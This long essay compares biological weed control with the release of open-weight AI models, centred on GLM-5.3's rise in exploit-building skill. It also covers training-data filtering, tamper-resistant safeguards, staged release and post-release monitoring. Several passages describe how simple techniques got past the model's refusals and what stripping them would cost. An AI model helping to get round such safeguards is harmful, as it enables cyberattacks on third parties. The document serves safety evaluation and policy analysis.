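Short days cause the beetle to stop breeding and prepare for winter. In the first beetles released, this happened when daylight fell below roughly 14 hours 40 minutes. At 44° north, about where the Chinese beetles came from, midsummer days last about 15½ hours, which leaves plenty of time to breed. At 35° north, even the longest day lasts only about 14½ hours. Beetles released in the south went dormant in midsummer and had to survive for months until spring. They generally failed to establish below about 38° north.

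This gave some protection to the southwestern willow flycatcher, the endangered bird that nests in tamarisk, because most of its habitat lies further south. The protection didn't last. For *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion of Diorhabda carinulata*, Bean, Dalin and Dudley (2012) collected beetles from four North American sites seven years after the introduction. The day length at which half of the beetles went dormant had fallen, and it was lowest in the south. At one site, the change gave the beetles 16 more days of breeding a year.

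The beetles reached the flycatcher partly because people had carried some to southern Utah. Evolving better timing helped them thrive there and keep spreading south, even after APHIS ended its release programme in June 2010.

Even a perfect host-range test would have missed this change, because the beetle's diet stayed the same. The danger arose because a limit on its range, which people had assumed was fixed, changed. The change also made the beetle better at controlling tamarisk, so a programme that selected only for tamarisk control would have favoured it.

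### GLM-5.3: two months of further training

A developer can choose which skill to reward and start training, whereas evolution depends on useful variations appearing and spreading. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, which was 59 days after it published the weights of GLM-5.2. The company kept the same base model, meaning the model produced by the long first stage of training on text. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows.

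*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai gave the model long practical tasks in simulated workplaces and rewarded it for completing them. In one task, the model had to find out why a program ran slowly, fix the problem and prove that the fix worked. Z.ai needed more of these workplaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some. It deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks rose more than the company intended.

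KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's results for the two versions. Baptista and Chen's Reuters report gives the comparison with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's closed model available only to vetted organisations.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
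| ExploitGym, two hours | Attack-building tasks completed | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Attack-building tasks completed | 39 | 130 | 247 |

The model's measured improvement depends heavily on the test. Its CyberGym score rose by only 7.3 points, partly because a score of 77.2 left little room to rise, while the number of attack-building tasks it finished in two hours more than tripled. An evaluator who used only CyberGym would have seen a modest improvement.

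The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2 was five weeks old when Z.ai announced the new version. Its findings about GLM-5.2 were still true, but they no longer showed what someone could build from the same base. In principle, anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have trained it further, although few had Z.ai's staff, computers and collection of practice tasks. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had also overtaken GLM-5.2. CAISI found that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

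### The two-week delay

Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people would modify or use the model after release.

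Z.ai published the weights on August 28. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service. Such a condition applies to a few large cloud companies, but not to a criminal group running the model on rented machines.

### Anthropic's warning and the replies

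On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests of the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself and had no meaningful safeguards against misuse. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

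*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the main comparison, between GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release generally. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent.

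GLM-5.2 had scored zero on those 100 tasks, and Anthropic took the rise to 4 percent as a sign that the model had crossed a threshold. That may be right, but the earlier zero calls for the same caution as a row of untouched safflower plants. If GLM-5.2 made one independent attempt at each task, zero successes are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/100)). The older model may already have had a little of the skill, in which case training improved an existing skill rather than adding a new one. Either way, someone deciding whether to publish a model can't assume that a score of zero on release day will last.

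Anthropic competes with Z.ai by selling access to closed models, and it gains if customers and governments come to distrust open ones. Its choice of comparison also matters, because GLM-5.3 was close to Anthropic's best model of April but, by Z.ai's own figures, well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks.

But organisations that don't sell a rival model found much the same about GLM-5.3's abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the US government considered it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading US systems. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in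 a similar but not identical test. An evaluation published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on October 30 found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Supporters of open release accept that the model is capable but dispute the implications. Z.ai argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software need such tools as much as the few companies that Anthropic selects. According to Axios, Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Fasano and colleagues agree that security defenders can benefit.

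The argument had also become commercial and political. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Huang has a commercial stake too, because Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

Some experts compare open models with Linux, a free operating system whose faults a large community finds and repairs. The comparison holds for faults that a model's users want fixed, but not for misuse. People install Linux repairs to protect their own computers, whereas someone using a model to attack others has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

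*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before Anthropic's tests, suggested that the threat might not justify the alarm. Its evidence was that in July Kimi K3 had failed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models did so on about 20 with their safeguards off. Within about two months, Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 had made that reassurance outdated.

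### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Weed biologists guard against change mainly by choosing an insect that would have to change in many ways before it could harm another plant. A trained refusal is more like the single deterrent chemical in van Klinken and Edwards's exception, because in both cases the ability already exists and only one barrier prevents its use. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would be the closest equivalent to a naturally specialised insect.

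The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some. One filter flagged documents containing terms from a list, and a second program checked whether the flagged documents were a concern. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

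The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on biological threat material for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models still substantially resisted learning it. Safeguards added after a model's main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps, and the protection from filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best alternative tested. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

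The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. An insect that can't digest a plant gets no such help. The filter also removed many harmless documents, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, which is only one part of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which can learn more from less text, would need stricter filtering. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, about 109 times as many as the models in the experiment.

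A March 2026 survey of the field, which shares its first two authors with *Deep Ignorance*, describes mixed results elsewhere. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole area of science. It has been less effective against simple tendencies, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests, and on narrow scientific topics. OpenAI's researchers found that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. The survey suggests that details of the method matter, but developers often don't publish how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily work out why one filter succeeded and another failed.

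Cyber skills are probably the hardest case. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computers. GLM-5.3 gained its new skill by practising on code, so removing every hacking manual from its training text might not have prevented that. A programming model that couldn't recognise a security flaw would also be a worse programmer, whereas a weevil that eats only one species of thistle is still a good control agent.

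### Safeguards that resist modification

Developers can also leave the knowledge in and train the model so that later changes to its weights are less likely to bring out harmful behaviour. This would suit cyber skills better than filtering, since defenders could keep using them. It would also avoid training a new model from scratch, which filtering requires if the original data contained the dangerous text.

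*Media Monitor* reports that a recent preprint found no current safeguard that withstands every kind of tampering. A safeguard that doubled an attacker's costs could still deter some people, but the starting cost may be low. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. Making that 100 times as expensive would raise the cost to $120,000, which an organised criminal group or a government could still afford.

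Filtering and resistant training could work together. Filtering would keep out material that few honest users need, and resistant training would protect what remains. For now, neither gives an evaluator good reason to assume that a model's abilities will stay as they were on release day.

### Testing for the descendants

Van Klinken and Edwards suggest that biologists could sometimes breed an agent under artificial selection to see whether it can get better at using another plant. Evaluators can similarly train a model further before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The GLM-5.3 case suggests that they should include ordinary training as well as deliberately harmful training, because much of the unexpected gain came from a general effort to improve the model's programming. They could also measure the dangerous skill at several points during training. If the score is still rising when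 the money runs out, the last result is only a lower bound on the skill that further training could produce.

An evaluator can also put an expiry date on the finding. For GLM-5.2, even two months would have been too long. It would help to name events that make the finding expire early, such as a new version built on the same base or a training method that produces large gains elsewhere. With an expiry date, governments would know when to test again, and another developer couldn't cite an old result as proof that a similar model is safe.

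The third precaution is a margin. Suppose a model scores s on a dangerous skill, evaluators expect later training and tools to add g, and the highest acceptable score is L. The developer should then publish only if:

s + g < L

With a limit of 50 on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have passed with its score of 24.4. The same base model reached 54.4 two months later, so a margin of 25 points would have been too small. An evaluator who had estimated g from the CyberGym scores would have allowed about 7. A margin of 30 or more would have blocked it, but would also have blocked many models that nobody ever made dangerous. Regulators face the same trade-off when they refuse safe insects. Nobody has enough past cases to estimate g well, and publishing scores before and after each round of training would be an easy way to collect them.

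Evaluators also need a margin for barriers outside the model. KIberblick calls GLM-5.3's hardware requirements brutal and puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes. That figure probably assumes heavy compression, since it allows only about 2.3 bits per weight. These requirements keep the model off ordinary laptops today, but people may find ways to transfer its skills to a smaller model, and cheaper machines will eventually run the large one. A safety finding that relies on scarce hardware therefore depends on a limit that can change, like the day-length requirement that restricted the tamarisk beetle's range.

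## Staged release and monitoring

A safety margin is a forecast, so someone has to check later whether it was right. Biologists usually can't remove an agent that is doing harm, but they can limit the damage. They can stop people from spreading it further, as APHIS did when it ended the tamarisk beetle programme, and protect the plants most at risk. They can also change how they test the next agent. After the trouble with the gorse pod moth, New Zealand researchers began releasing only populations they had tested.

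To do any of this well, they need to know whether the insect reduces the number of other plants, not just whether it sometimes feeds on them. A few chewed leaves may make no difference to how many plants there are a decade later. One of the few studies to measure this effect took place in western Canada.

### A weevil, a weed and a native plant

Canada approved the root weevil *Mogulones crucifer* in 1997 to control houndstongue, a Eurasian weed of pastures and forest clearings. The choice was risky by modern standards because the weevil had developed on 9 of 22 North American species in host-range tests, though usually much less well than on houndstongue.

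In *Nontarget herbivory by a weed biocontrol insect is limited to spillover*, Catton, Lalonde and De Clerck-Floate (2015) tested whether the houndstongue weevil could live on *Hackelia micrantha*, a native wildflower in the same family as houndstongue. They chose it because the weevil prefers *Hackelia* to everything except houndstongue and its closest relatives. They released 300 weevils at each of nine sites in Alberta. The wildflower grew among houndstongue at some sites, while others had almost no houndstongue. Comparing the two would show whether the wildflower faced sustained attack or only spillover from nearby houndstongue.

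The researchers recorded feeding for three summers, then dug up and dissected plants to look for eggs. After two years they found no weevils at the sites without houndstongue. Elsewhere, feeding on the native wildflower was rare and light. Of the plants with feeding scars, 90 percent of the houndstongue contained eggs, compared with 30 percent of the wildflowers. Someone who counted only scars would have greatly overestimated how often the weevil bred on the wildflower.

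A second study, *Biocontrol insect impacts population growth of its target plant species* (2016), asked what the feeding did to plant numbers. The researchers followed individual plants from year to year, at sites where they had released weevils and at sites where they hadn't, and put the results into a matrix model. Such a model sorts plants into stages, such as young rosettes and flowering plants. A table, or matrix, A holds the rates at which plants in each stage survive, move to another stage and produce new plants. Multiplying this year's numbers by the table gives next year's:

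n(t + 1) = A · n(t)

In the long run, the population multiplies by a fixed factor, λ, each year. It grows if λ is above 1 and shrinks if λ is below 1.

In a simplified example, each flowering plant leaves four rosettes and dies, and 40 percent of the rosettes survive to flower a year later. Each plant then has 1.6 successors after two years, so λ, the factor by which the population multiplies each year, is √1.6, or about 1.26. If weevils halve the rosettes' survival, λ falls to √0.8, or about 0.89, and the population shrinks by 11 percent a year. If they kill only one in 20 of the rosettes that would have survived, λ is still about 1.23, so the population keeps growing even though a visitor would find dead plants.

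The Canadian results followed this pattern. The weevils killed so many houndstongue rosettes in the year after release that the weed's λ fell below 1, but the wildflower's λ never did. Some wildflowers right beside the release points died or lost their flowering shoots, but the researchers found that survival, growth and reproduction had no significant effect on the difference between sites with and without weevils.

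The study covered only two year-to-year changes, and a slow decline could take longer to show. But the results from sites without houndstongue make its findings more convincing. The thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus* harmed Platte thistle because the weevil could live on that plant where its preferred weed was absent. *Mogulones* apparently can't live on *Hackelia micrantha* without houndstongue nearby. If land managers are still worried about a particular group of native plants, Catton and colleagues recommend clearing the houndstongue around it.

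The United States never approved the weevil, but it crossed the border anyway. In 2010 a federal pest alert made it illegal to help the weevil spread. Maggio (2024), in *Interactions Between Mogulones crucifer and Target and Non-Target Boraginaceae Species*, monitored 14 sites in Montana and Washington for three years. Houndstongue declined consistently. Some native plants also declined, but their declines did not match the amount of feeding or egg-laying. The study provides weaker evidence than the Canadian experiment because Maggio studied places the weevil had already reached and could not choose where to release it. Maggio recommends longer studies to find out why the native plants declined.

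### Checking the laboratory against the field

The Canadian work examined one plant closely. In New Zealand, Barbara Barratt's team compared laboratory and field results across dozens of species for two parasitic wasps that farmers needed to control pasture weevils. New Zealand released *Microctonus aethiopoides* in 1982 after limited testing found no attacks on other species, and *Microctonus hyperodae* in 1991 after much more thorough testing.

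*Laboratory nontarget host range of the introduced parasitoids* (Barratt, Evans and colleagues, 1997) reports laboratory tests of both wasps, done after their release, and compares the results with weevils collected outdoors. Later work extended the comparison.

| Wasp | Other species attacked in the laboratory | Other species attacked in the field |
|---|---|---|
| *M. aethiopoides* | 14 of 19 | 16 of 49 |
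| *M. hyperodae* | 7 of 31 | 3 of 48 |

The laboratory tests correctly identified *M. aethiopoides* as the more dangerous wasp. In one pasture it parasitised 71 percent of the weevils of a native species. *M. hyperodae* attacked very few individuals of any other species, though it had spread less widely and arrived in the country nine years later. The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because researchers tested and collected different species.

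The comparison also revealed a mistake in the original tests of *M. aethiopoides*. Those tests had included *Rhinocyllus*, a weevil New Zealand uses to control thistles, and the wasps ignored it. The team believes this was because testers ran the experiment in autumn, when the weevil is dormant. The wasp stalks moving prey, so it doesn't respond to a weevil that sits still. It does attack active *Rhinocyllus* in the laboratory and outdoors, and regulators might have refused the wasp if they had known this. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by giving a model a broken tool and recording the failure as a lack of skill.

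Habitat as well as ancestry affected which species the wasp attacked. *Rhinocyllus* is only a distant relative of the target pest, but it lives on thistles that grow in alfalfa fields, where the wasp hunts. Some closer relatives live in shrubland and have escaped attack. *Predicting Non-Target Impacts of Parasitoids* (Barratt, Phillips and colleagues) asks biologists to follow up releases routinely to check their quarantine predictions.

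### Why few programmes pay for monitoring

Hinz and colleagues call systematic monitoring of the plants at risk "still rare" and say it is what the field most needs. Suckling and Sforza concede that most programmes lack such studies.

South Africa's silverleaf nightshade beetle is known to have attacked eggplant once, in a private plot, and Hinz and colleagues learned of it from a researcher's personal communication. Van Lenteren and Bueno (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, looked for reports of harm among 1,099 natural enemies listed for Latin America and the Caribbean. Apart from the cane toad and the mongoose, they found only one imported predator with such reports, the harlequin ladybird. It has settled in ten countries of the region, with reported declines in native ladybirds in four of them. In the other six, native ladybirds may not have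 declined, or nobody may have counted them. Van Lenteren and Bueno note that until about 50 years ago, people usually didn't monitor releases for harm.

Funding is the main obstacle to post-release studies. Williams (2017) explains in *Post Release Evaluation* that funders have seen them as "an expensive luxury". They would rather spend money on the next weed than study an agent that has already succeeded, and they see little point in documenting one that failed. Graduate students therefore do much of the work. Yet the studies can be worth their cost. When New Zealand's heather beetle did poorly, researchers found that the local beetles were unusually small and often died in winter, so they brought in more from Scotland to breed with them.

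Some funders have made monitoring routine. In 2015, the group that pays for most of New Zealand's weed agents adopted a monitoring protocol with minimum standards. In South Africa, the government department that funds most of the research has to evaluate the results, and researchers there published studies of 23 weeds in about ten years. APHIS permits for new agents require monitoring, but only of the target weed. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, a review of US weed agents, recommends that permits also require monitoring of other plants.

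Monitoring costs can be modest. Since 2007, Idaho has used a simple protocol that land managers and volunteers can follow, and the state now has more than 15 years of data for some weeds. Hinz and colleagues also suggest saving money by planting the species at risk in a garden where the agent already lives.

### Releasing a model in stages

Biologists monitor organisms after release because they have few ways to test them between the quarantine laboratory and the open field. Van Driesche and Hoddle suggested that releases on islands could help biologists learn how accurate their predictions are, but the cactus moth's spread from Nevis shows how far an organism released on an island can travel.

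AI developers have a better option. They can let people use a model for months without giving anyone the weights, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Thinking Machines Lab set out a plan of this kind in July 2026. It proposes widening access only when the evidence supports it, through steps such as a monitored online service, fine-tuning on the company's own servers and early access for vetted defenders. A model that is too risky to publish today might become safe to publish later, once defenders have prepared. (The company sells a fine-tuning service, so this approach also suits its business.)

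Early access for a few partners shows what skilled people can do with the model and gives defenders time to repair their software. But a small group that the developer picked for being trustworthy is unlikely to discover everything that a large and partly hostile public would try.

A monitored service reaches the public, so the developer can see what people ask for, which tricks get past the safeguards and how often anyone attempts something dangerous. It can't see what people would do without the safeguards. People with serious criminal plans also have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, so a few months with few dangerous requests may only mean that they are waiting for the weights.

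Hosted fine-tuning comes closer to open release because customers change the model itself. The developer can inspect their training examples and test the altered models for dangerous skills. This could show whether ordinary training brings out an unexpected ability, as happened when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. It would reveal less about deliberate misuse, since few people would upload weapons data to a company that might inspect it.

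Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that each step lets more people misuse the model, and that the steps must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. How quickly is hard to settle. If a certain kind of serious misuse comes to light on average once every 30 days, the chance of seeing at least one case in t days is:

1 − e^(−t/30)

That gives about 31 percent for 11 days and 95 percent for 90 days.

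Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, as Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports. It published the weights eleven days later, on July 27, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The public test was not growing for part of that time. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after three days because it had run out of computing capacity.

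Moonshot had also announced the date in advance, with a clock on its download page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), counting down to July 27. The company could presumably have delayed the release if it had found something alarming, but a public countdown makes that harder. Z.ai at least gave safety as its reason for holding back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A stage works as a test only if the developer decides beforehand what result would delay the next stage.

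### What people can still observe after publication

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't see most of the model's use. Willison (2026) noted on July 27 that seven providers were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different hosts. Each host can monitor its own customers, but Moonshot, the model's developer, can't monitor them all. Its licence requires a separate agreement with companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million in a year. Moonshot could use those agreements to require reports of misuse, though it is unclear whether it does.

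Other evidence is public. Sites such as Hugging Face count downloads, which roughly indicate a model's popularity but miss copies people pass on. These sites also host modified versions, often with a description of the changes, so anyone can look for versions with refusals removed and test their capabilities. Government institutes can retest the original as methods improve. If the results are alarming, the developer can withhold its next model, a hosting site can remove a dangerous version, and software makers can fix the flaws attackers are most likely to use.

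Reports from victims and investigators are the most direct evidence of harm. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

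This is evidence that criminals use open models, and it supports the worry about cost more than the one about unheard-of skills. It doesn't show how much of the rise would have happened anyway. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, just before the increase began, but other models and tools were improving at the same time. Some attackers also used resold access, which keeping weights closed would not have prevented.

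The Canadian researchers could separate the weevil's effect from other causes because they had sites without weevils. An open model reaches every country at once, so there is no untouched site for comparison. Investigators could instead compare the kinds of attack that the model makes much easier with the kinds it barely helps with. If attacks of only the first kind increased after the release, that would be better evidence that the model was responsible.

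### Predictions that can fail

Barratt's team could check the wasps because they had test results for particular species. A developer's statement that a release is "not likely to add material risk" is much harder to check. A study would be more useful if it began with specific predictions published with the weights.

| Prediction before release | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|
| Removing the model's refusals will cost at least $10,000 | The cheapest method that works after one, three and six months |
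| Further training won't raise its score above 40 percent on a test of building attacks | The scores of the strongest modified versions |
| Investigators will find the model in fewer than 5 percent of the AI-assisted attacks they examine | Incident reports that identify the model |

The developer would also state how confident it was. If it gives a prediction a probability p, and records the outcome o as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't, a standard penalty for error is:

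(p − o)²

If a developer is 90 percent sure that removing the refusals will cost at least $10,000, and someone does it for $1,200, the penalty is 0.81, compared with 0.25 if the developer had said 50 percent. Averaging these penalties over many predictions and releases would show whose forecasts deserve trust. The recorded outcomes could also help developers set limits, as New Zealand's field surveys did for insects.

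The study would also need measurements from before the release. South African researchers counted prickly pears in Kruger National Park for five years before they released an insect against them, so they could tell the insect's effect from normal changes in the population. AI developers release models too often to wait five years, but governments could collect figures on AI-assisted attacks continuously and use them as a baseline for every release. An independent body should probably check for harm, since a developer has little reason to look for it from a model it has already replaced.

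### Use that leaves no trace

When a person runs a small model at home, nobody records the questions or the answers, so the use itself can't be monitored. Monitoring is more feasible for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at four bits per weight it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most people will have to use a hosting company, which can keep records, or rent machines, which at least leaves a customer account.

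Harm can also leave traces when the use that caused it doesn't. Catton and colleagues examined the plants rather than following every weevil. Investigators can similarly examine a break-in, the attacker's software or a seized computer. But these traces can mislead, as feeding scars can. Code that looks machine-written doesn't show which model wrote it or whether the attacker could have managed without help.

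Investigators will therefore miss many cases. If they identify a model in only one in 20 of the attacks that involve it, the chance of recording none of N attacks is 0.95^N. With 58 attacks, that chance is still about 5 percent. A record with no attacks means little unless somebody has estimated how often investigators would recognise the model.

For common crimes such as fraud and break-ins, even poor detection will eventually reveal a pattern that defenders can respond to. The objection is much stronger for rare disasters. Someone who used a model to help make a biological weapon might leave no visible sign until people fell ill. A developer who can't rule out that kind of help before publishing the weights should not expect monitoring to give a warning in time.
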